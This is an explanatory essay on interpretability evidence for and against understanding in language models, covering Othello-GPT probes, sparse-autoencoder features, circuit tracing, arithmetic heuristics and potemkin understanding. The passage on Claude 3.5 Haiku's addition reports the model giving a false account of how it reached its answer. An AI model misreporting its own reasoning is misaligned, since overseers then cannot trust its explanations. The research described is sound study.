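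Later work on similar networks has made the result more general but also more complicated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums.

Networks can also learn to multiply on such a clock, but for some time nobody could explain how. Analysts looked for a few frequencies, as in addition, but the networks seemed to use all of them at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they seemed to do so only because the analysts used a method suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms, and when the analysis takes this into account, the pattern is as simple as it is for addition.

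The trick is easy to see with remainders after division by 7. The powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, in that order. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, second and third, to get five. The fifth number is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Leibniz's visitor, looking for the wrong thing, could have examined this network for years and reported finding only numbers.

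### A board that the model never saw

The addition network handles a fixed rule, but understanding a conversation also requires keeping track of a situation as it changes. Researchers first studied this kind of tracking closely with the board game Othello.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board with 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times during the game.

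In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as E3 and D6, and the network had to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules or a description of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy.

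To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games from its training. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it can't just have been repeating games it had seen.

To find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, they trained probes, small separate models that try to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

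score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe has a w and a b for each state a square can be in, which here means black, white or empty, and it picks the state with the highest score.

Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for probes of an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which have a ReLU between two multiplications, were wrong about only 1.7 per cent. These stronger probes might have been computing the board themselves from a record of the moves. But then they should also have done well on the untrained network, where they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

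*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the simple probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than directly recording whether the disc is black or white. Linear probes trained to tell "mine" from "yours" classified up to 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly.

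A little algebra shows why this change made such a difference. Let black be 1 and white be −1, both for the colour of a disc and for the player to move, and let a disc's owner be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

colour = player to move × owner

A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers. If the network stores whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, the probe can read that directly. To get the piece's colour, it would have to multiply that value by one for whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The first researchers had described the pieces by colour, but the network stored them by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

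A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations until their probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, while leaving the list of moves the same. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit, because it was predicting moves for the real board, and 0.12 with the edit.

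They repeated the experiment with boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's most impressive result, because the network can't have seen a game that led to such a board. It must have been applying something close to the rules of Othello to whatever position its activations represented.

Nanda and colleagues could make the same edits by simple addition:

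new activations = old activations + strength × "mine" direction

This flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine", with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the board, with 0.02 errors.

On the three-tier account, Othello-GPT is evidence for state-of-the-world understanding, since the network tracks changing facts and uses them. However, its internal representation of the board doesn't explain all of its behavior. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts are enough once few squares are empty. But editing the represented board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

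The state of the game is also unusually easy to reconstruct, because the list of moves determines the position of every disc. The man's message about the chisel leaves most of his situation open. He doesn't say how his father died, whether they got on or how he feels about the tools he gave away, so to follow the message well, a model would have to work out what is likely.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board and developed very similar features, so the original result is less likely to be a quirk of one small network. But Yuan and Søgaard also trained their models on Othello games, so the study doesn't show what models learn about the world from ordinary text.

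### Directions in a chat model

A probe can detect only what a researcher thinks to look for, and a chat model could represent almost anything. Inspecting activations one number at a time doesn't help much either, because a single number often responds to several unrelated subjects.

The usual explanation is that a model stores its concepts as directions, and stores more of them than its internal space has dimensions. Ordinary space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. These directions interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm if only a few are active at a time. This explanation, called superposition, is still a hypothesis.

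Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to separate the directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial chat models. They took activations from halfway through the model and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break them up and put them back together:

strength of feature i = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ b + (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

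The first line is a linear probe with a ReLU applied to its output. Training penalized both inaccurate reconstruction of x and strong feature activations, so the autoencoder learned to set most of the strengths to zero. The largest version had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The researchers did not specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. They looked at the texts that activated a feature most strongly and tried to say what those texts had in common.

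One of these features corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check its specificity, meaning whether the bridge is present when the feature is active, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate about 1,000 examples on a scale from 0 to 3. When the feature was strongly active, the text was almost always about the bridge. The feature was also active, but more weakly, for other bridges, tourist attractions and San Francisco landmarks.

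Sensitivity is whether the feature is active when the input is about the bridge or shows it. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and in each language the feature was more active on average than any other feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. They describe their sensitivity test as a basic check because they had no unbiased way to collect every sort of text about the bridge.

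Finally, they tested whether the feature affects what the model does by clamping it, which means holding its strength at a fixed value, while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, the model normally explains that it doesn't have one. With the feature clamped to ten times its highest normal value, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The public could talk to the altered model for a short time, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how its replies turned to the bridge whatever the subject was.

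The demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name fits only its strongest activity. Templeton and colleagues answer that strong activity has the most influence on the model's behaviour. But in the demonstration, the feature was clamped at ten times its normal maximum, far beyond anything that happens in an ordinary conversation. Clamping shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but not how much it contributes when somebody asks how to get to Sausalito.

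Some of the less famous features are better evidence that a model responds to meaning. One is active when a programmer misspells the name of a variable, writing "rihgt" for "right", in three programming languages. It isn't active when the same misspelling occurs in walking directions written in English, but it is active when a program divides by zero. So, unlike ELIZA's rules, the feature doesn't depend on the letters. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the result the program would have produced without the bug.

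Another feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers. In one test, a function called "bar" passed its numbers to a second function and did no arithmetic itself. The feature was active on "bar" if the second function added and inactive if it multiplied. The name was the same in both programs, and only what the function computed had changed.

Templeton and colleagues also looked at a case much closer to the man's. They gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for the features that made it more likely to continue with "sad" than with "happy". They measured the effect of each active feature by setting it to zero, one at a time, which is a far gentler intervention than multiplying it by ten. The two features with the largest effects were one that is active when somebody wants to be alone and one that is active when somebody is sad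 or grieving. The sadness feature was already active at "John feels", though the text had not mentioned sadness.

So the model had inferred something about John's state of mind from what he said, and the inference affected its answer. The inference may have been simple, because people in stories who ask to be left alone are very often sad, and a crude link between the two ideas would be enough. It would be stronger evidence of understanding if the sadness feature stayed inactive when John wanted to be alone to wrap a present. An active sadness feature also doesn't mean that the model itself is sad.

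All these features bear on conceptual understanding, the tier at which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues found a more recent example, a feature for eyes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that it is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in ":)", and on the lines of code that draw the eyes in a picture of a face. These inputs share almost no characters.

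The list of features is far from complete, though. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They think that they may have missed most of the model's features and that extracting them all with the same method would take much more computing power than training the model did.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features show what a model detects in a text, but an answer usually depends on how several features work together. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

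Templeton and colleagues saw early signs of such a computation. They asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento) and again set features to zero one at a time. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. California, Los Angeles and the Lakers do not appear in the question. When they asked instead for the team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, but the California and Los Angeles features made little difference. The model was using the facts about Bryant that each question required. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked and that the same analysis was less informative for other questions.

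In 2025 Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers replace the model's feed-forward steps with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then trace which features influence which others on the way to one answer. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the question to the predicted token.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a range of tasks. In the best-known example, the model has to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes the graph, which has roughly these steps.

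1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates a feature for saying the name of a capital.
3. The two together make "Austin" the most likely next token.

Dallas and Austin often occur in the same texts, so a model could have learned to output "Austin" when a prompt contains "Dallas" and "capital", without using Texas as a middle step. Deciding between the two explanations requires changing the model's representation of Texas and leaving everything else as it was. If the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin, this change should not affect its answer.

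When the researchers replaced the model's Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento", according to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the study. The question still said "Dallas", and no text about Dallas would lead a model to expect that answer. As Pfungst did in his tests of Clever Hans, the researchers separated two possible causes, and they found that the answer changed with the state represented inside the model even though the city in the question stayed the same.

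In a similar experiment, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small", and it answered "large". When they replaced the activations for "antonym" with those for "synonym", it answered "little". The part of the computation that specifies the operation is therefore at least partly separate from the part that specifies the word, as we would expect in a system that can apply the same operation to many words.

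The Dallas circuit belongs mainly to state-of-the-world understanding, because it connects a city to its state and the state to its capital. Both connections are memorised facts, and the model could not have derived from a rule that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model goes beyond memorisation when it combines them to answer a question. It could have learned each fact from a different text, so nobody needs to have written down the answer to every question about a city and a capital.

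Other researchers have found the same steps elsewhere, which matters because one question in one model would be weak evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, studied questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Earlier researchers had grouped the parts of a circuit by hand and decided what each group did, which left room for wishful thinking. Arora and colleagues automated both tasks. A program grouped parts that responded to the same words and had the same effects on the answer, and a language model then described each group.

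The researchers scored a description by having another model use it to predict the group's effects, then measuring how well the predictions matched the real ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.81 for effects on the answer, and human-written ones averaged 0.65. Both kinds averaged about 0.78 for predicting which words a group responded to. The researchers still chose the questions and the number of groups, but they no longer decided what each group meant.

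Lindsey and colleagues also found that a "next-word predictor" can plan beyond the next word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it chose the word that would end a line before writing the line, then worked out "the sentence that gets it there" (*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*). The model still produced one token at a time, but some of its activations concerned a word several tokens away and influenced the words in between. Training to predict the next token therefore allows planning but doesn't guarantee it, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding models never learned to look ahead like this.

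These experiments are good evidence that a model can answer through intermediate steps that correspond to facts about the world, but they don't show how often it does. Circuit tracing works on one prompt at a time, and its graph describes a replacement model that only approximates the original. The questions are also short and have a single right answer, so that everyone can agree in advance on the middle step.

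Anthropic concedes in its post that it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

A version of the Texas experiment for the chisel would leave the man's message unchanged, find the activations that represent his father as the chisel's owner, and replace them with activations that represent a shopkeeper as the owner. The model's original question was whether the man's father had ever tried to teach him. If the replacement changed this to a question about what made him buy the chisel, the original question depended on whose chisel it was. If the question stayed the same, it probably depended on something else.

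## Findings that count against understanding, and doubts about the methods

Suppose the model passed the test with the chisel's owner, but then asked another user, who had just written that he never met his father, whether his father had taught him to use a chisel. Most people would take back some of the credit they had given the model. A tutor would reason similarly if her student got top marks on her arithmetic tests but did no better than guessing on other teachers' tests. She would start to suspect that she had been reusing questions and that he had memorised the answers.

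Grzankowski and colleagues call this way of arguing the robustness strategy. Applied to a language model, it runs as follows.

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on one of these tasks.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

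This is a better argument than the one from matrix multiplication, because its second premise could have turned out false. How far confidence should fall depends on how likely the failure was if the model does have the ability. With the invented pass rates from the earlier Sally-Anne example (0.9 for a model that tracks beliefs, 0.4 for one that matches surface features), one failure shifts the odds by six to one towards surface matching. But if something else about the task makes both kinds of model fail often, 80 per cent of the time for the belief tracker and 90 per cent for the surface matcher, the same failure shifts the odds by only nine to eight.

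### Failures with other causes

Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers instead of letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a limit of perception rather than of thought. For example, a person may know the alphabet but be unable to read the bottom line of an eye chart.

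Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it actually does. A student might pass an exam by cheating, or fail it from nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers use this distinction to discount models' successes but rarely apply it to their failures.

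To test a model's grammar, a researcher can ask it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or she can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. The first method requires the model to comment on grammar, which is an extra task that many people who speak grammatically are bad at.

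In another case, people had beaten models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model can also fail because it stops computing too soon. In one puzzle, someone wants to put glow sticks in mason jars but has to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. An experimental model that can repeat its internal computation any number of times, using the same weights, ranked "jars" higher after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher after more.

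Replies of this kind can turn into excuses, since there is always something else to blame. Researchers can guard against this by removing the suspected cause and testing the model again. For example, Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If this reply is right, a model that has grasped the analogy should recover when given the tool.

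People make comparable errors. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer two, although Noah built the ark. Early or small language models often gave the same answer. Models have also made mistakes on altered versions of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "This boy is my son." The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have still given this answer when the story says that the mother died or that the surgeon is a man. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a question triggers a learned answer too quickly, though they admit that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle. The comparison shows that a system able to reason can make such mistakes, but it does not show that the models can reason.

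Lists of failures also go out of date. A model that writes out intermediate steps can spell "strawberry" one letter at a time before counting the letters, which removes the original obstacle. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that tasks in constructed languages were hard for models that do well on standard tests, such as GPT-4, which had scored 92.0 per cent on a test of mathematical word problems. The paper argues that its tasks do test reasoning, because much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction that is sensitive to meaning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and another of the models, Qwen3-32B, from 2025, so their difficulties don't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

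A sceptic who relies only on a model's failures has to keep finding new ones. Evidence about the model's mechanism can be more useful, because it can explain why the model fails and suggest where it will fail next.

### Sums from many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for such evidence because a model could either learn a general method or memorise the answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's output with its output from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and checked whether the model's answer changed.

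A few attention operations carried the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for nearly all of the performance. A neuron is one entry in the longer vector inside a feed-forward layer.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted which problems made each neuron active. One neuron was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but a handful of them can do it together. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a higher score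 from all three.

About 91 per cent of the most important neurons fitted a rule that the researchers could name. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied dropped by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems dropped less. The model had enough relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but those rules raised the score of the right answer less than they did on problems it got right.

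Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor a list of memorised sums. The finding refutes the natural assumption that a model which subtracts correctly must be using something like the method children learn at school. It is less clear whether it refutes anything more. The small network that adds on clocks also combines votes from several clocks, none of which can determine the answer alone. But its votes all follow from one trigonometric rule, so we can prove that the right answer will win. Nobody can prove that about a bag of heuristics, and Llama 3 8B does get some problems wrong.

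The models in this experiment treat each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama 3 8B) as a single token, so they can't easily work column by column. A model that receives separate digits might learn a different method. Another limitation is that the researchers chose the categories of rules themselves.

Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one can't be general. By their standard, the problem with a bag of heuristics would be that it generalises badly, not that it differs from human strategies.

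Claude 3.5 Haiku also doesn't add the way schools teach. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how it computes 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, and the other determines from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one and then added the tens.

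The model's explanation, that it carried the one, is a good explanation of addition but a false account of what the model had done. It probably learned to explain addition from people, who do carry the one, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. This matters for any theory that treats giving an explanation as a mark of understanding. People usually explain and calculate from the same knowledge, but this model used different mechanisms for the two, so the quality of its explanation was no guide to the quality of its method.

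### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much else:

force = G × mass of the sun × mass of the planet ÷ distance²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like this law. They trained one on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with a score above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

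They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it some correct forces as examples. A model that had been using forces all along should have learned this easily, but the forces this one produced were poor. Software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's output, and three of the five didn't include distance. The same software recovered Newton's law every time from the output of a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

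Each strange formula is weak evidence by itself, because the software will fit some formula to any bad predictions. Finding five of them is stronger evidence, since a model applying one law should have produced only one formula.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token with a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions began unrelated. Even after training, the vectors preserved the layout of space only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the model had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

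Liu and colleagues gave the transformer ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to its training inputs to keep small errors from building up. The transformer fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had, when it was given a long stretch of the orbit, but when it was given only the last few positions, it developed representations of the forces, as Newton's theory requires.

Near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the underlying law, but transformers can find it. The researchers helped by choosing a short window to suit a law under which the next position depends only on the most recent ones. A model that fits ellipses has still found a real regularity, as Kepler did, and it would be odd to say that he understood nothing about orbits.

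Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten of the force values, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models had to recognise gravity from ten numbers and then do hundreds of calculations. A failure could have come from either step.

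The same study complicates the evidence from Othello-GPT, whose moves change when researchers edit the board that its activations represent. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on Othello games and trained it further to output the whole board. It often put discs in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. This fits the earlier sign that Othello-GPT depends less on its full board once few squares are empty.

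They also gave networks a hundred examples of an arbitrary yes-or-no labelling of boards, and checked whether the networks would treat two sequences of moves that led to the same board alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703 and one that started from random weights scored 0.708, so learning the game hadn't helped. It did help on another new task, judging which colour had more discs, where it raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. The trained network apparently has useful information about the board but doesn't automatically rely on it when it has only a few examples to learn from.

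### Right definitions, wrong examples

Exams can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question will expose the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams made for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

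"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a set of questions that nobody who misunderstood the concept in a human way could answer all correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it passes the keystone but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it said the words didn't rhyme.

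The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues then asked it to judge examples of the concept, produce its own and edit others.

| Task | Reported failure rate | What the rate means |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28 per cent wrong, because guessing counts as 1 |
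| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent wrong |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40 per cent wrong |

They also asked each model to produce an example and later, in a separate conversation, to say whether it was a valid example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 still got about half of the editing tasks wrong, so its consistency didn't make it reliable.

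One could object that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring several correct judgements before crediting a model with the concept. Under this stricter test, the models' later answers were only modestly better.

Their definition has a more serious problem. It represents a person's or model's grasp of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and it counts any departure from the correct function as misunderstanding. By that standard, a poet who miscounts one syllable doesn't understand haiku. We wouldn't say that of the poet, because we distinguish a slip from a misconception, just as we distinguish performance from competence. The failed poem may also resemble the "strawberry" case, because rhyme depends on sound and a model that processes tokens doesn't receive sound.

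The study had no human comparison group for these tasks. Many of its examples are convincing, but the claim that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make the same mistakes is a judgement, not a measurement. Grzankowski and colleagues also question which departures from the human pattern should count. For instance, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is doubtful that a system without this discomfort has no beliefs. The safest conclusion is that a correct definition from these models was a much weaker reason to expect correct use than it is from a person.

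### Discovery and projection

Evidence from inside models is open to doubt, and this applies equally to evidence for and against understanding. Researchers recovered a game board from Othello-GPT's activations, but this may not show that the network knows the position. A scientist can similarly read the jet streams, bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, from the numbers in a climate simulation. The simulation doesn't understand jet streams, so the knowledge seems to belong to the scientist.

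The usual defence is to intervene on a model's activations as well as probe them. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model needs to register that the subject is plural. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from models' activations, the models became worse at choosing the verb, which shows that they had been using that information.

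This is a sound answer to one worry, but the climate simulation passes the intervention test too. If a scientist edits the wind speeds, the simulated storms move. A readable state that affects the output therefore isn't sufficient for understanding. Accounts of understanding differ on what the simulation lacks. It can work out what would happen if the air were warmer, which is one of Alison Hills's marks of understanding, but it can't follow or give an explanation. A language model that linked such a state to questions, explanations and new cases would have a stronger claim to understanding than the simulation.

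A system can also represent the present correctly and be wrong about how things change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied programs that learn to control simple simulated objects, such as a pole on a moving cart. They call a program's internal model faithful if it preserves the state of the environment and satisfies

learned rule(state now, action) = state that actually follows

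where both states are the program's own internal versions. In one test they supplied the exact state and corrupted only the rule. A probe could still read the state perfectly, while the predictions drifted and control got worse. None of the trained programs they examined solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully, even when it scored well. These programs aren't language models, but the lesson carries over to probes in general. A probe that reads the father as the chisel's owner wouldn't show that the model draws the right conclusions from it.

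#### Features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations up into features, raise a different doubt. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often score about as well on random networks as on trained ones by standard measures, including how well a language model can describe what activates a feature. Random networks can yield interpretable features because text has structure before any network processes it, and even a random network gives different words different vectors. A feature that is active on one particular word is therefore easy to describe, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything in training.

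The best-known features in Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to dismiss in this way. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge's name in Chinese, its name in Greek and a photograph of it. These inputs have nothing in common that would lead a random network to give them a shared direction. A single feature that unites such different inputs can therefore be stronger evidence that a model has learned something than a high average score across millions of features.

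Barez and colleagues list several known faults that sparse autoencoders have even when applied to trained models. Some features are duplicates, some split or absorb one another, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

#### Mappings that fit anything

Some researchers go further and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test this, they match the algorithm's intermediate results to parts of the network's activations, change one of those parts, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The test is demanding only if there are limits on how they can match the two.

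If a network gives correct answers and has a different activation for each input, a researcher can "find" in it any algorithm that gives the same answers, however roundabout.

1. Look up which input the activation came from.
2. Run the favoured algorithm on that input, and label the activation with the algorithm's intermediate results.
3. To change one of these results, work out what the algorithm would then answer, and swap in the activation of some input for which the network gives that answer.

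The matching procedure alone guarantees that the network will respond exactly as predicted. Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They also fitted such a mapping perfectly to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

The natural remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Researchers flipped a disc in Othello-GPT by adding a single direction to its activations, which was impressive because such a simple edit has little room to contain the rules of the game. But allowing only simple mappings can also hide what a network represents. Linear probes did badly on the same network until someone labelled the discs "mine" and "yours".

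#### Two readings of one circuit

Sometimes two explanations fit the same network equally well. Take a tiny circuit with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

One researcher says the circuit does logic. The first part detects "x and not y", the second detects "y and not x", and the output is 1 if either is true. Another says the circuit measures the distance between two numbers. Both researchers predict the same outputs for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so testing those inputs can't decide between them. If someone enters 3 and 1, the circuit outputs 2, which the second researcher predicted and the first did not. For a chat model, the corresponding test would be an unusual text for which the rival explanations predict different replies.

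Researchers may also find the important parts of a network without learning what they do. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) points out that neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits are involved in speech, but understood them better only after proposing what steps those circuits carry out. In language models, researchers located layers that seemed to hold a fact, then found that editing those layers didn't reliably change the fact as expected. Researchers can easily misidentify what a part does if they don't know the steps it carries out.

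Each of these worries calls for its own control.

| Worry | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe works out the answer itself | Train the same probe on an untrained network, or on shuffled labels |
| The information is present but unused | Erase or change it, and check the output |
| The state is right but the rule is wrong | Let the model predict several steps ahead, and compare with what happens |
| The feature reflects the text or the tool | Repeat the analysis on a random network and with a new random start |
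| The mapping could fit anything | Restrict it in advance, and try to fit it to a random network |
| Two algorithms fit equally well | Find an input or an intervention on which they disagree |
| The part matters, but its job is unknown | State the steps, and predict the effect of changing each one |

The evidence for the clock algorithm is unusually good by these standards, because the researchers stated every step and tested several of them. Most claims about commercial models have passed only some of the controls, and the same is true of debunking claims. For example, interventions support the bag of heuristics account, but people came up with its categories by looking at plots.

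### Several mechanisms in one model

Even perfect methods might not give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model understands, because a model can contain both a sound mechanism and a shallow one for the same task. Millière and Rathkopf describe how the two can interfere. In the network that learned clock arithmetic, for example, memorised answers interfered with the sound mechanism for a while.

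The altered surgeon riddle may work in the same way. Suppose the story now says that the mother died and that the surgeon is a man. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a mechanism that follows the story adds 2 to the score of "father", and a memory of the original riddle adds 4 to the score of "mother". If these are the only candidates, softmax gives "mother" a probability of 0.88, and the model gets the riddle wrong. Without the memory, "father" would have a probability of 0.88. The wrong answer therefore doesn't show that nothing in the model followed the story. Solving the original riddle doesn't show that the model reasoned, either, since the memory alone is enough to produce the right answer.

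For this reason, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recommends asking which mechanisms carry out a given task in a given model, rather than how sophisticated language models are as a class. People also use a mix of mechanisms. A child may know 7 × 8 by heart and work out 17 × 8, and nobody thinks the memorised part shows she doesn't understand multiplication. But teachers have a fair idea of how children combine memory and calculation, so they can tell a lot from a few well-chosen questions. Nobody yet knows how language models combine them, so a correct answer to one question is weaker evidence of how the model will do on the next.

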